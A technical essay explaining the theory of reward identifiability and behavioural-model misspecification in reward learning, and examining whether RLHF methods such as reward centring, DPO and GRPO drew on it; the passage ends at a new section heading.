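# How alignment practitioners have used the theory of reward identifiability and misspecification

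## What does the theory say, and what would count as using it?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that uses people's actions and choices to infer what they want. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number. Researchers then train a system to make that number as large as possible. An engineer can write the rule for a board game by hand, with one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Nobody knows how to write one for "a helpful and honest answer", so researchers infer it from human data.

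In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older approach, a researcher observes behaviour, such as someone's driving, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Developers of language models have mostly used comparisons instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. Engineers use many of these judgments to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score. They then train the language model to write replies that score well.

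Neither approach works without a behavioural model, meaning an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does or chooses. In IRL researchers usually assume that people act optimally, or optimally with some noise. In RLHF the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

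P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward of A and exp is the exponential function. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%.

Since 2017 a small group of theorists, several of them at Oxford, has been proving what inferences of this kind can and cannot recover. Their results seem relevant to anyone who trains a system on human judgements. Whether the people who train language models, set laboratories' safety agendas or write about alignment strategy have used them depends a good deal on what exactly the results are.

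### A harmless gap and a harmful error

Suppose reply A has a reward of 2 and reply B a reward of 1. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. If the rewards were 102 and 101, the prediction would be the same because the gap is still 1, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two cases. This is called partial identifiability, when several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well. Those functions form an equivalence class. In this example, it hardly matters which one an engineer ends up with, since A beats B by the same margin in all of them.

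The other problem, misspecification, looks similar but is much worse. It is a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and the way people choose. Suppose reply A is truly worth 1 and reply B is worth 0, but B is longer and raters unintentionally add 1.5 to its value for length. They then choose as if B were worth 1.5, so A wins only 38% of the comparisons. An engineer who fits the Bradley-Terry model to these choices will conclude that B is better than A by 0.5, and collecting more comparisons will only make the engineer surer of the wrong ranking. The engineer can't detect the error from the comparisons of A and B alone, because a 38% win rate is consistent with the Bradley-Terry model.

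### What unlimited data leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much the main kinds of human data leave undetermined about the reward. They use the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task with many steps. An agent moves among a finite number of states, and each action leads to a next state with some probability. Each step earns a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy is a rule for how to act in every state.

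The theory models each kind of data as a function f that maps a reward function to what an observer would see after unlimited observation. Two reward functions are in the same equivalence class if f gives the same output for both. A task that requires the reward, such as finding the best policy, also sorts reward functions into classes, because some differences between them don't affect the task's result. The data suffice for the task when any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same result for the task.

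Most of the answers involve two kinds of change to a reward function. In potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, each state s receives a credit Φ(s), and the reward for a step from s to s′ changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Along any path, all the credits cancel except the one at the start, so the total discounted reward of every path from the same start changes by the same amount. The other change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's average reward fixed.

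| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays undetermined | Enough to rank all policies in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | No, only to find the best policies |
| Noisily optimal demonstrations | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of action | Potential shaping with equal credit at every starting state, and the rewards of steps that nobody can reach | Yes |
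| Noisy comparisons that may include fragments of any length | Only the rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Comparisons without error | At least the scale of the rewards | Not always, where outcomes depend on chance |

The first row holds for a demonstrator who sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best. The second row assumes one of two specific kinds of noise. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes better actions with exponentially higher probability, and a maximal causal entropy demonstrator trades off reward against keeping their behaviour random. Both leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward.

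Raters who err in the Bradley-Terry way are more informative than perfect raters, because how often they err depends on how much better one option is. A perfect rater picks A every time, whether A is better than B by 1 or by 3. A Bradley-Terry rater picks A 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so an observer can work out the size of the difference from the percentages. Skalse and colleagues, who call this Boltzmann noise (the formula is the same for comparisons), point out that the gain depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data, since an observer needs the exact probability for each pair. Other kinds of error may carry no such information.

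They find that the ambiguity of most kinds of data does no harm if the aim is to find the best policy in the environment where the data came from. It can do harm when the learnt reward is used in a new environment. Suppose the reward is known only up to S′-redistribution, and some action leads to different next states in the new environment, or to the same ones with different probabilities. Then the data place no limit on the average reward that the learnt function assigns to that action there. The result holds in this strong form only for reward functions that depend on the next state, and it is weaker for simpler ones.

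Suppose a language model gives a single reply, with the prompt as the state and the whole reply as the action that ends the episode. Potential shaping then amounts to adding a constant to the score of every reply to a given prompt. This preserves the ranking of replies to that prompt. Because raters compare only replies to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts. It could be 100 for a question about tax and zero for a request for a poem. Comparing the raw scores of the tax answer and the poem is therefore meaningless until somebody fixes the constants by convention.

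All of these results assume that people choose as the behavioural model describes. Skalse and colleagues think this assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, and they left the case where it fails for later work.

### Wants and weaknesses

Learning the raters' biases from the same data as their preferences would not fix the length problem, because different combinations of the two can predict the same choices. In the case of the 38%, the raters may want quality but have a bias toward length, or they may simply like long replies, so that B really is worth 1.5 to them. An engineer who has only the choices cannot tell which is true.

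Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this difficulty as a theorem. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to recover p and R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume, in the observer's favour, that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly and also knows the environment, so further observation would add nothing.

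Without further assumptions, a person's behaviour cannot reveal their reward function. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour, so every reward function is compatible with everything the person does. Using a result from Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that an agent with this uncertainty cannot avoid high regret by acting cautiously. Whatever policy it follows, its regret under some candidate reward function is at least half the worst possible.

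Impossibility results like this are common in learning theory, and the usual way out is Occam's razor: prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. What they found is that some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever reward it receives.
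- The person wants exactly what they do. The observed action earns 1 in each state and every other action earns 0, and the planner grabs the largest immediate reward.
- The person hates everything they do. The observed action costs 1 and every other action is free, and the planner seeks out the smallest immediate reward.

The proof starts from the fact that if a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function reproduces it. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the absurd pairs can be written as the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so its complexity is within a small constant of the minimum. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations such as "pick the largest" or "reverse the sign" are short to write. Somebody could design a language in which the right answer had the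 shortest program, but they would need to know the answer already.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is more complicated than any of these. They argue that such an account needs a lot of detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what a person will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. They also note that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what counts as rational. These reasons are decent but not conclusive. The negative conclusion does not depend on the conjecture, because they also proved that reversing the signs of both planner and reward function yields a pair that fits equally well and is about equally simple. So even if the sensible account were among the simplest, Occam's razor would not let us distinguish a person's goals from their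 exact opposites.

They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are claims about what people want, or about how they go wrong, that no amount of observation could supply. An engineer who fits the Bradley-Terry model has already assumed that raters report their true preferences with noise of a particular shape and no systematic bias. That assumption is enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but this doesn't settle how much damage the assumption does if it is false.

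### How wrong the assumed model may be

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the question a formal shape. Let f be the behavioural model that an analyst assumes and g the one that people really follow. The true reward function is R*. The analyst observes g(R*) and settles on some reward function R_h that would explain it under the assumed model, so that f(R_h) = g(R*). The analyst also has to decide which reward functions count as equivalent for the purpose at hand. Then f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

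1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are equivalent as well, so the method works when the model is right.
3. Every behaviour that g can produce, f can produce too.
4. f and g are different.

Condition 1 is the main requirement. In the length example, suppose rewards count as equivalent if they rank the replies in the same order. When the true rewards are (1, 0), biased raters choose A 38% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model produces the same 38% from the rewards (0, 0.5). These two sets of rewards rank the replies in opposite orders, so condition 1 fails, although the other three hold.

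In general, a mistake in the assumed model of people's behavior is harmless if and only if they behave exactly as the model would predict for some reward function equivalent to their own. Which mistakes this allows depends on how strictly equivalence is defined, and Skalse and Abate use two definitions.

The looser standard requires the learnt reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The Boltzmann-rational model meets this standard for any pattern of behaviour in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the likeliest, whatever the exact probabilities. Raters can therefore be erratic in many ways without violating these conditions, but a length bias that makes the worse reply win most of the time does violate them.

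On the stricter standard, the learnt reward function must put all policies in the same order as the true one. The Boltzmann-rational model then tolerates error only in the temperature parameter, which sets how noisy the choices are. If raters are half as sensitive to differences in reward as the analyst thinks, and the true gap between two replies is 1, they choose the better reply in 62% of comparisons instead of 73%, and the analyst infers a gap of 0.5. Every gap shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same. This guarantee assumes one temperature for everything a person does. It doesn't cover raters who are more sensitive to differences between arithmetic answers than between poems, although the best reply to each prompt still ranks first. The maximal causal entropy model likewise tolerates error only in its own noise parameter, and the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates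 no misspecification.

Under nearly any plausible behavioural model, neither standard is met if the analyst is wrong about the discount factor or the dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead to next states). This result is limited because the standards require exactly the same optimal policies or exactly the same order of policies. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that an analyst who was nearly right about the discount factor would get nearly the right policies, but they left the question for further work.

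### Small mistakes with large effects

Later work did not confirm this, at least as a guarantee. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced the yes-or-no test of equivalence with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 when two reward functions put all policies in the same order, 1 when they put them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for most pairs. Under this measure, a behavioural model is ε-robust if the learnt reward function is guaranteed to lie within ε of the true one.

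They proved that if the analyst's discount factor differs from the person's at all, there is no guarantee better than 0.5 in any environment where actions affect what happens next. In their example, a person can travel from a start to a destination either directly or by way of a stop. One could take any reward function for this journey, add 990 to the step from the start to the stop, and subtract 1,000 from the step from the stop to the destination. For a person with a discount factor of 0.99, the changes cancel, since 0.99 × 1,000 is 990, and behavior stays the same. With a factor of 0.98, the changes make the detour worth 10 more than before, which could be enough to turn the worse route into the better one. Larger numbers can make this difference as large as one likes.

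If the person discounts at 0.99 and the analyst assumes 0.98, the same behaviour can come from two reward functions for which the analyst would calculate different best routes. Whichever one the analyst infers, the other may be the true one. The figure of 0.5 arises because some of these indistinguishable pairs are nearly 1 apart, and no single guess can be closer than half that distance to both.

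The same is true of the dynamics. On a grid with a slippery floor, someone who tries to step right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 3 for landing directly to the right and 0 for either diagonal. Another gives −3 for landing directly to the right and 3 for either diagonal. Trying to step right has an expected reward of 1 under both, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where steps never slip, stepping right earns 3 under the first and −3 under the second. An analyst who watches people walk on the slippery floor but assumes it is dry cannot tell which of the two reward functions those people have.

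Skalse and Abate also looked at small disturbances in the behaviour itself, such as those that come with any finite sample. No continuous behavioural model, including the standard noisy ones, is robust to them, because a person who barely prefers A to B behaves almost exactly like a person who barely prefers B to A. If A is better by 0.02, raters choose it 50.5% of the time, and a shift of one percentage point reverses the inferred ranking. Requiring reward functions to be large overall does not solve this, because a reward function can be large in ways that affect no decision, such as potential shaping, while the differences that do affect decisions remain small.

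The distance deliberately ignores scale, so it counts the reversal of a tiny preference as a total failure, even when acting on the wrong one would leave the person almost no worse off in their own terms. More importantly, the definition of robustness is a worst-case one, as Skalse and Abate say, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, even if the inference would go well for nearly all the others. Few people probably have preferences that award 990 for reaching a halfway stop and take back 1,000 for leaving it. If an analyst could rule out such reward functions in advance, some of the negative results might go away, though the analyst would have to be sure of not ruling out the true one. The theorems establish that there is no guarantee, but not how large the error will usually be.

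*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who tested IRL with a range of biases from behavioural psychology. Wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate, an improvement the theory cannot guarantee.

The paper that cites them, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026, is the fullest statement of the theory. It combines the earlier results on ambiguity and misspecification in one framework. Skalse and Abate advise using IRL with caution when the aim is to learn what people really want, and examining the learnt reward functions carefully. They also list what the paper leaves out: finite data, several agents at once, and people who discount the future hyperbolically, as psychologists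 think most of us do.

Some of the theory does not apply to chatbots. When a language model gives one reply and the episode ends, every reply leads to the same next state. The theorem about discount factors explicitly excludes such environments, and the result about misspecified dynamics is irrelevant because there are no dynamics to get wrong. Both results apply again when a model acts as an agent over many steps. Biased raters are a problem for chatbots and agents alike.

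### What would count as use

A result from this literature could appear in practice as a step in a training recipe, a function in a software library, a warning that changes a research plan, or a premise in an essay on strategy. In each case, the practitioner may have taken the point from the theory, reached it some other way, or not used it.

**Cited use** means that a practitioner applies a result and names the theory as its source. The evidence is a passage that cites the theory and shows that the result affected what someone did. For example, a developer might cite Skalse and colleagues when explaining why a training method never compares raw scores between prompts. A paper that lists the same work among twenty others in its introduction is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone knew of the work, or knew that it is usually cited.

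**Independent use** means that a practitioner applies the same point without drawing on this literature. It is probably common, because some of the results are easy to find in other ways. Anyone who looks at the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, can see that a constant added to both rewards cancels out, and anyone who reads enough replies from a trained model may notice that they are getting longer. Dates can settle some cases. For example, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons in 2017, so their method cannot have drawn on theorems from 2022. Other cases depend on whether a document supports a step with its own derivation, an experiment, or a reference to statistics or economics. Potential shaping needs particular care, since engineers who use it may have learned it from the 1999 paper rather than from the later work on reward learning.

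**No use** is the hardest of the three to establish. The best evidence is a practitioner who discusses a result and gives reasons for setting it aside. The next best is a complete recipe, preferably with code, showing that a step the result bears on doesn't take it into account. Failure to mention a result is poor evidence, because companies publish only part of what they do and ideas also spread through conversation. Armstrong and Mindermann's acknowledgements thank Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, who all co-wrote that 2017 paper on learning from comparisons. The theorem might have influenced later work by any of them that doesn't cite it, and a bibliography can't show whether it did.

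A result must also bear on the decision in question before its absence matters. A team that trains a chatbot on single replies has no need to mention sensitivity to the discount factor. But if the same team knows that its raters favour long answers and fits a Bradley-Terry model to their choices without correcting for this, the theory does apply, and it is fair to ask why the team did not use it.

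## How does RLHF handle what comparisons cannot determine?

Raters' comparisons determine the scores of replies to a prompt only up to a shared constant. Engineers still have to deal with that constant because some training steps depend on the actual numbers a reward model outputs. They have handled it in several ways since 2017, and most of their papers make clear where they learned that comparisons don't determine it.

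### The constant cancels twice

If r(x, y) is the reward of reply y to prompt x, adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every reply to x does not change any Bradley-Terry win rate. The data are therefore exactly as likely under the shifted rewards as under the original ones.

The constant cancels again when the engineer trains the language model. Engineers rarely let a model chase the reward without restraint. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities have drifted apart, so the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

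average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β):

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible replies y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding C(x) to the rewards multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), so the policy does not change.

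Suppose the reference model writes replies A and B equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The factors exp(reward/β) are exp(2) = 7.39 for A and exp(0) = 1 for B, so the best policy writes A 88% of the time. With rewards of 101 and 100, both factors are exp(200) times larger, and the best policy still writes A 88% of the time.

This works because the reward arrives once per reply, undiscounted. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for each whole summary and a discount factor of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token (a word or part of one), a constant of 100 added to the reward would be worth 37 to a reply of 100 tokens and 13 to a reply of 200. The model would then learn to write shorter replies even if raters had no preference for brevity.

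### What fixes the scale

Doubling every reward, unlike shifting it, changes the predicted win rates. A gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2, and the predicted win rate goes from 73% to 88%, so data in which the better reply wins 73% of the time rule out the doubled rewards. Bradley-Terry comparisons therefore fix the scale of the rewards, with the raters' noise as the unit. A gap of 1 is whatever difference in quality leads raters to pick the better reply 73% of the time. The policy depends only on r/β, so doubling both the rewards and β would leave it unchanged.

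Comparisons can determine the scale of a reward only if raters sometimes make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using comparisons between short video clips. Some experiments replaced the human contractors with a synthetic rater that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. If one clip beats another every time, the Bradley-Terry fit keeps improving however large the gap between their predicted rewards becomes. The scale then depends on other constraints on the network, such as a penalty on large weights, and not on the rater.

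In a follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz and colleagues called the reward's scale "arbitrary" because the reward model learns only from comparisons. That is right for a rater who never errs, but too strong for the Bradley-Terry model they used. They rescaled the rewards every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. They chose the standard deviation by experiment because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards.

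### Subtracting an average

Christiano and colleagues had also normalised their rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation. They called this a typical preprocessing step that was especially suitable because "the position of the rewards is underdetermined", but cited no source for the remark. They also compared their rewards to Elo ratings in chess, which are underdetermined in the same way, since a chess federation could give every player an extra 1,000 points without changing any predicted result.

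Unlike a chatbot, an agent in a game collects a reward at every step, and raters who compare clips of equal length cannot detect a constant added to each step's reward. If the agent's actions affect how long the game lasts, that constant affects its behaviour. A bonus of 1 per step gives the agent a reason to stay alive, while a penalty of 1 per step gives it a reason to end the game quickly. Setting the mean reward to zero would therefore be a choice about which behaviour to encourage. Comparisons between clips of different lengths would determine the constant, as follows from Skalse and colleagues' result for fragments of any length.

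For language models the adjustment became simpler. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model at the end of training so that the human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average, and gave no reason. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues did nearly the same for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They added a bias so that replies written by their labellers scored 0 on average, explaining without citing a source that the loss "is invariant to shifts in reward". Both adjustments shift every reward by the same amount, so they set the average over all prompts but leave the differences between individual prompts' constants as they were after training.

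Adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy, but it can make training noisier, because training works by sampling replies and adjusting the model after each batch. Suppose a policy writes A and B equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0, and has a single adjustable number that makes A more likely as it increases. In the simplest method, each sampled reply changes this number by its reward times 0.5, upwards for A and downwards for B. The changes are 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.25 in favour of A. With rewards of 101 and 100, they are 50.5 and −50. The average is still 0.25, but a small batch could easily move the number the wrong way. If the engineer first subtracts the mean reward of 100.5, both changes are exactly 0.25 in favour of A.

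Identifiability and noise reduction are both good reasons to subtract an average, and an engineer who had never thought about identifiability would still want to reduce noise.

### An algorithm that depends on the constant

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the clearest case of an identifiability argument doing real work in a training method. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and train the language model on the comparisons directly. They started from the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

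r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it. But it is the same for all replies to a prompt, so β log Z(x) is another constant that comparisons cannot determine, and it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula then predicts the raters' choices using only the probabilities of the two replies under the model in training and under the reference model. An engineer can compute all of these, and so can adjust the language model until it predicts the comparisons well. The result is the policy that RLHF would have been aiming for.

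There is an obvious worry that dropping the constant might exclude some reward functions. Rafailov and colleagues dealt with it in three steps:

1. They define two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent reward functions imply the same choices by raters.
2. Equivalent reward functions also have the same best policy under the KL penalty, so it is enough to find any one member of the right class.
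3. Under mild assumptions, every class contains a member of the form β log(π/π_ref). Nothing is lost by looking only at rewards of that form.

In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, β log Z(x) is about 0.72. Subtracting it from each reward gives 0.28 and −0.72, which are β times the logarithms of 0.88/0.5 and 0.12/0.5. Rewards of 101 and 100 give the same two values. DPO fixes the constant by requiring the probabilities to add to 1, a constraint that any language model meets automatically.

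The argument has the same structure as the framework that Skalse and colleagues had published the year before. In both, one identifies the reward functions that the data cannot distinguish, then checks that the task does not require distinguishing them. But Rafailov and colleagues cite none of the papers on reward identifiability. They describe the ambiguity as well known for the Plackett-Luce models, which extend Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings, and cite Plackett's 1975 paper on permutations. They cite Bong and Rinaldo (2022), a paper on the statistics of the Bradley-Terry model, for the need to add constraints before one can guarantee anything about the fitted rewards. They take the formula for the best policy from earlier work on reinforcement learning, going back to 2007.

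"Direct Preference Optimization" also uses the equivalence class to reinterpret earlier work. It argues that scoring replies relative to a human-written one amounts to a rough estimate of β log Z(x) from a single sample. This interpretation fits a baseline taken separately for each prompt, but fits less well with the single shift described for InstructGPT and the Reddit summaries.

In the DPO paper's experiments, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the usual reinforcement learning at its best setting. But DPO still fits a Bradley-Terry model, so if raters are biased toward longer summaries, the language model learns that bias directly instead of through a reward model.

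### A case where the constant decides the winner

Engineers sometimes train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that a reply which fools one model won't fool the others. A cautious way to combine them is to take the lowest score that any model gives. Suppose two reward models score two replies:

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Lower score** | **1** | **3** |
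| Model 1, shifted by −5 | 0 | −1 |
| Model 2, unchanged | 1 | 3 |
| **Lower score after the shift** | **0** | **−1** |

The shift changes the winner from reply B to reply A. Yet model 1 predicts in both versions that raters will choose A over B 73% of the time, so no amount of comparison data could determine which version to use. Averaging the two models avoids the problem, because B leads by 0.5 both before the shift (3.5 to 3) and after it (1 to 0.5).

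Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran into this at Google DeepMind and Google Research while testing such ensembles. They pointed out that the constant can depend on the prompt, and that minimums and medians across models are meaningless if each model has its own constants. One shift for the whole model wouldn't be enough here, because a model that scores 5 too high on one prompt and 5 too low on another already has the right average. Their remedy was to add a penalty to the loss for each pair of replies, where y⁺ is the one the rater preferred, y⁻ is the other, σ is the logistic function and η is a small positive number:

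loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

Training minimises the loss, so the penalty pulls the two scores toward opposite sides of zero. (Eisenstein and colleagues wrote the objective as a quantity to maximise but printed a plus sign before the penalty, which would drive the scores away from zero. Their text makes clear that they intended the opposite.) Model 1's scores of 5 and 4 would become 0.5 and −0.5, and model 2's scores of 1 and 3 would become −1 and 1. A's lower score is then −1 and B's is −0.5, so B wins.

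The penalty puts zero halfway between the two replies in each training pair, but other conventions fit the data equally well, so this result does not show that B is better. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, make the reward unique by assuming that the reward of one reference reply is known. If the reference is A and its reward is 0, the models score the replies (0, −1) and (0, 2), and A wins when each reply is judged by its lower score. If the reference is B, the scores are (1, 0) and (−2, 0), and B wins. Under this convention, taking the lower score means keeping the reference unless every model prefers the alternative, which is at least a defensible rule. Centring gives the minimum a definite value, but whether it is the right value depends on what the engineer wants from a cautious rule.

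The penalty also does slightly more than choose a constant. With one pair per prompt, it can fall to zero without changing the gap between the scores. But if raters have compared A with B and B with C, the scores in each pair can sum to zero only when A and C have the same score, so the penalty pushes the scores of A and C closer together. This effect should be small if η is small.

This didn't matter very much in these experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain average, which doesn't need centring, usually did as well, or nearly as well, as any other rule, and that the minimum was worse overall. When they used the average of five of their largest reward models, each pretrained from a different random seed, to pick the best of many sampled summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summaries beat the starting model's 90% of the time. With a single reward model of that size, the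 figure was 85.3%.

Practitioners also found an ambiguity unrelated to the constant. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best. Adding a constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt can't cause this, because it doesn't change their ranking. The models disagree because a finite set of comparisons is consistent with many ways of scoring unfamiliar replies. Theorems that assume unlimited data don't cover this ambiguity, which seems to have a larger measurable effect on training than the constant does.

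Ensembles also don't help when all the reward models make the same error. About 8% of the replies in the helpfulness data were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's replies were lists, because all the reward models in the ensemble gave lists higher scores.

### The setting in TRL

The centring penalty is now an option, center_rewards_coefficient, in TRL, the open-source Hugging Face library that many engineers use for this kind of training. Its value is the η in the formula above. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* guide lists the default as None, which turns the penalty off, and recommends 0.01. At that value, a pair with scores of 5 and 4 incurs a penalty of 0.01 × 81 = 0.81, well above the pair's main loss of 0.31, so even a small coefficient strongly penalises a large constant in the scores.

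The guide presents the option as a convenience, since engineers often want scores with a mean of zero and usually get them by computing the average and subtracting it. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which matches the library's features to the papers behind them, gives the theoretical reason for the penalty, "resolving the issue of underdetermination". It credits Eisenstein and colleagues and prints the formula with the correct sign. Leaving the penalty off by default is reasonable because an engineer who trains one reward model and compares only replies to the same prompt doesn't need it. In another library, EasyDeL, the *reward config* sets the same option to 0.1 by default to prevent "reward drift".

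*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes a penalty that looks similar to Eisenstein and colleagues' but has a different effect. The paper reports that scores from the reward model for the ChatGLM chatbots fluctuated a great deal during training, and that the developers added a term resembling L2 regularisation to make training stable. This term pulls each score toward zero separately. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 incur no penalty under Eisenstein and colleagues' approach, because their sum is zero. The ChatGLM term still penalises them, and the only way to reduce that penalty is to narrow the gap between them. The term therefore removes the constant but also shrinks the differences that comparisons do determine.

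### Averages within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper in 2024, removes the constant without changing the reward model. For each prompt the language model writes a group of replies. The training code takes each reply's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of reply i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

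Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the constant C(x) for each prompt, because C(x) is part of every reward in the group and therefore part of the mean. Rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and so do rewards of 102, 101, 101 and 100.

Rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 give the same advantages again, this time because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. This discards the scale of the rewards for each prompt, although Bradley-Terry comparisons contain information about it. A prompt whose replies hardly differ in reward gets as much weight as one whose replies differ ten times as much. In the formula for the best policy, this is roughly like using a different β for every prompt. One variant in Hugging Face's index divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, which preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between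 rewards. The index recommends this variant for better learning and doesn't mention what raters' choices reveal about scale.

Engineers subtract the mean reward even when there is nothing to identify, so identifiability can't be their main reason. DeepSeek, for example, used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1 with rule-based rewards, such as rewards for correct answers to math problems. These rewards have no unknown constant, but subtracting the mean still makes training less noisy. Hugging Face gives this reason for RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the others.

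### Where the engineers got it

By the standard set out earlier, none of these fixes is a cited use of the theory.

| Fix | Source credited for the ambiguity | Verdict | Effect beyond the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero mean and constant spread (Christiano and colleagues) | None | Independent use | Resets the scale |
| One shift for the whole model (Reddit summaries, InstructGPT) | None | Independent use for InstructGPT; unclear for the summaries, where no reason appears | None |
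| DPO (Rafailov and colleagues) | Plackett; Bong and Rinaldo | Independent use | None on the reward, but it removes the need for a separate reward model |
| Centring penalty (Eisenstein and colleagues, TRL) | None beyond Bradley and Terry, for the model itself | Independent use | May narrow some gaps slightly |
| Penalty on each score (ChatGLM) | None | By-product of a fix for unstable training | Shrinks all gaps |
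| GRPO | Not needed for the method | By-product of noise reduction | Discards the scale of each prompt |

The evidence that these methods did not draw on the identifiability results is strongest for DPO, because Rafailov and colleagues name a different source. It is weaker for the centring penalty, because Eisenstein and colleagues cite another 2022 paper by Skalse, on reward gaming, and may also have seen the identifiability results. But they did not need those results, since their derivation takes one line.

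Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains in one sentence that only differences in scores matter. Zeng and colleagues present the lack of a unique reward as part of discrete choice theory, which psychologists and transport economists developed long before RLHF. For single replies, then, the general theorems confirmed what engineers could already learn from statistics or from the formula itself.

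None of these adjustments corrects for rater bias. In the example of raters who add 1.5 to the value of a long reply, a Bradley-Terry fit scores the better reply 0 and the longer one 0.5. Centring turns these scores into −0.25 and 0.25, and GRPO turns them into −1 and 1, so the longer reply still scores higher. DPO also trains the language model toward the longer reply, though it does so without computing a score.

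## Has anyone changed training because the assumed model of human raters is wrong?

Researchers have changed training for this reason in experiments. Comparisons alone can't separate raters' biases from their preferences, so correcting for the biases requires something else, such as a model of how raters go wrong, a second kind of data, or a decision about which features of a reply shouldn't count. Researchers have tried all three, though mostly on small models or with biases they planted themselves.

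### The cost of a wrong model

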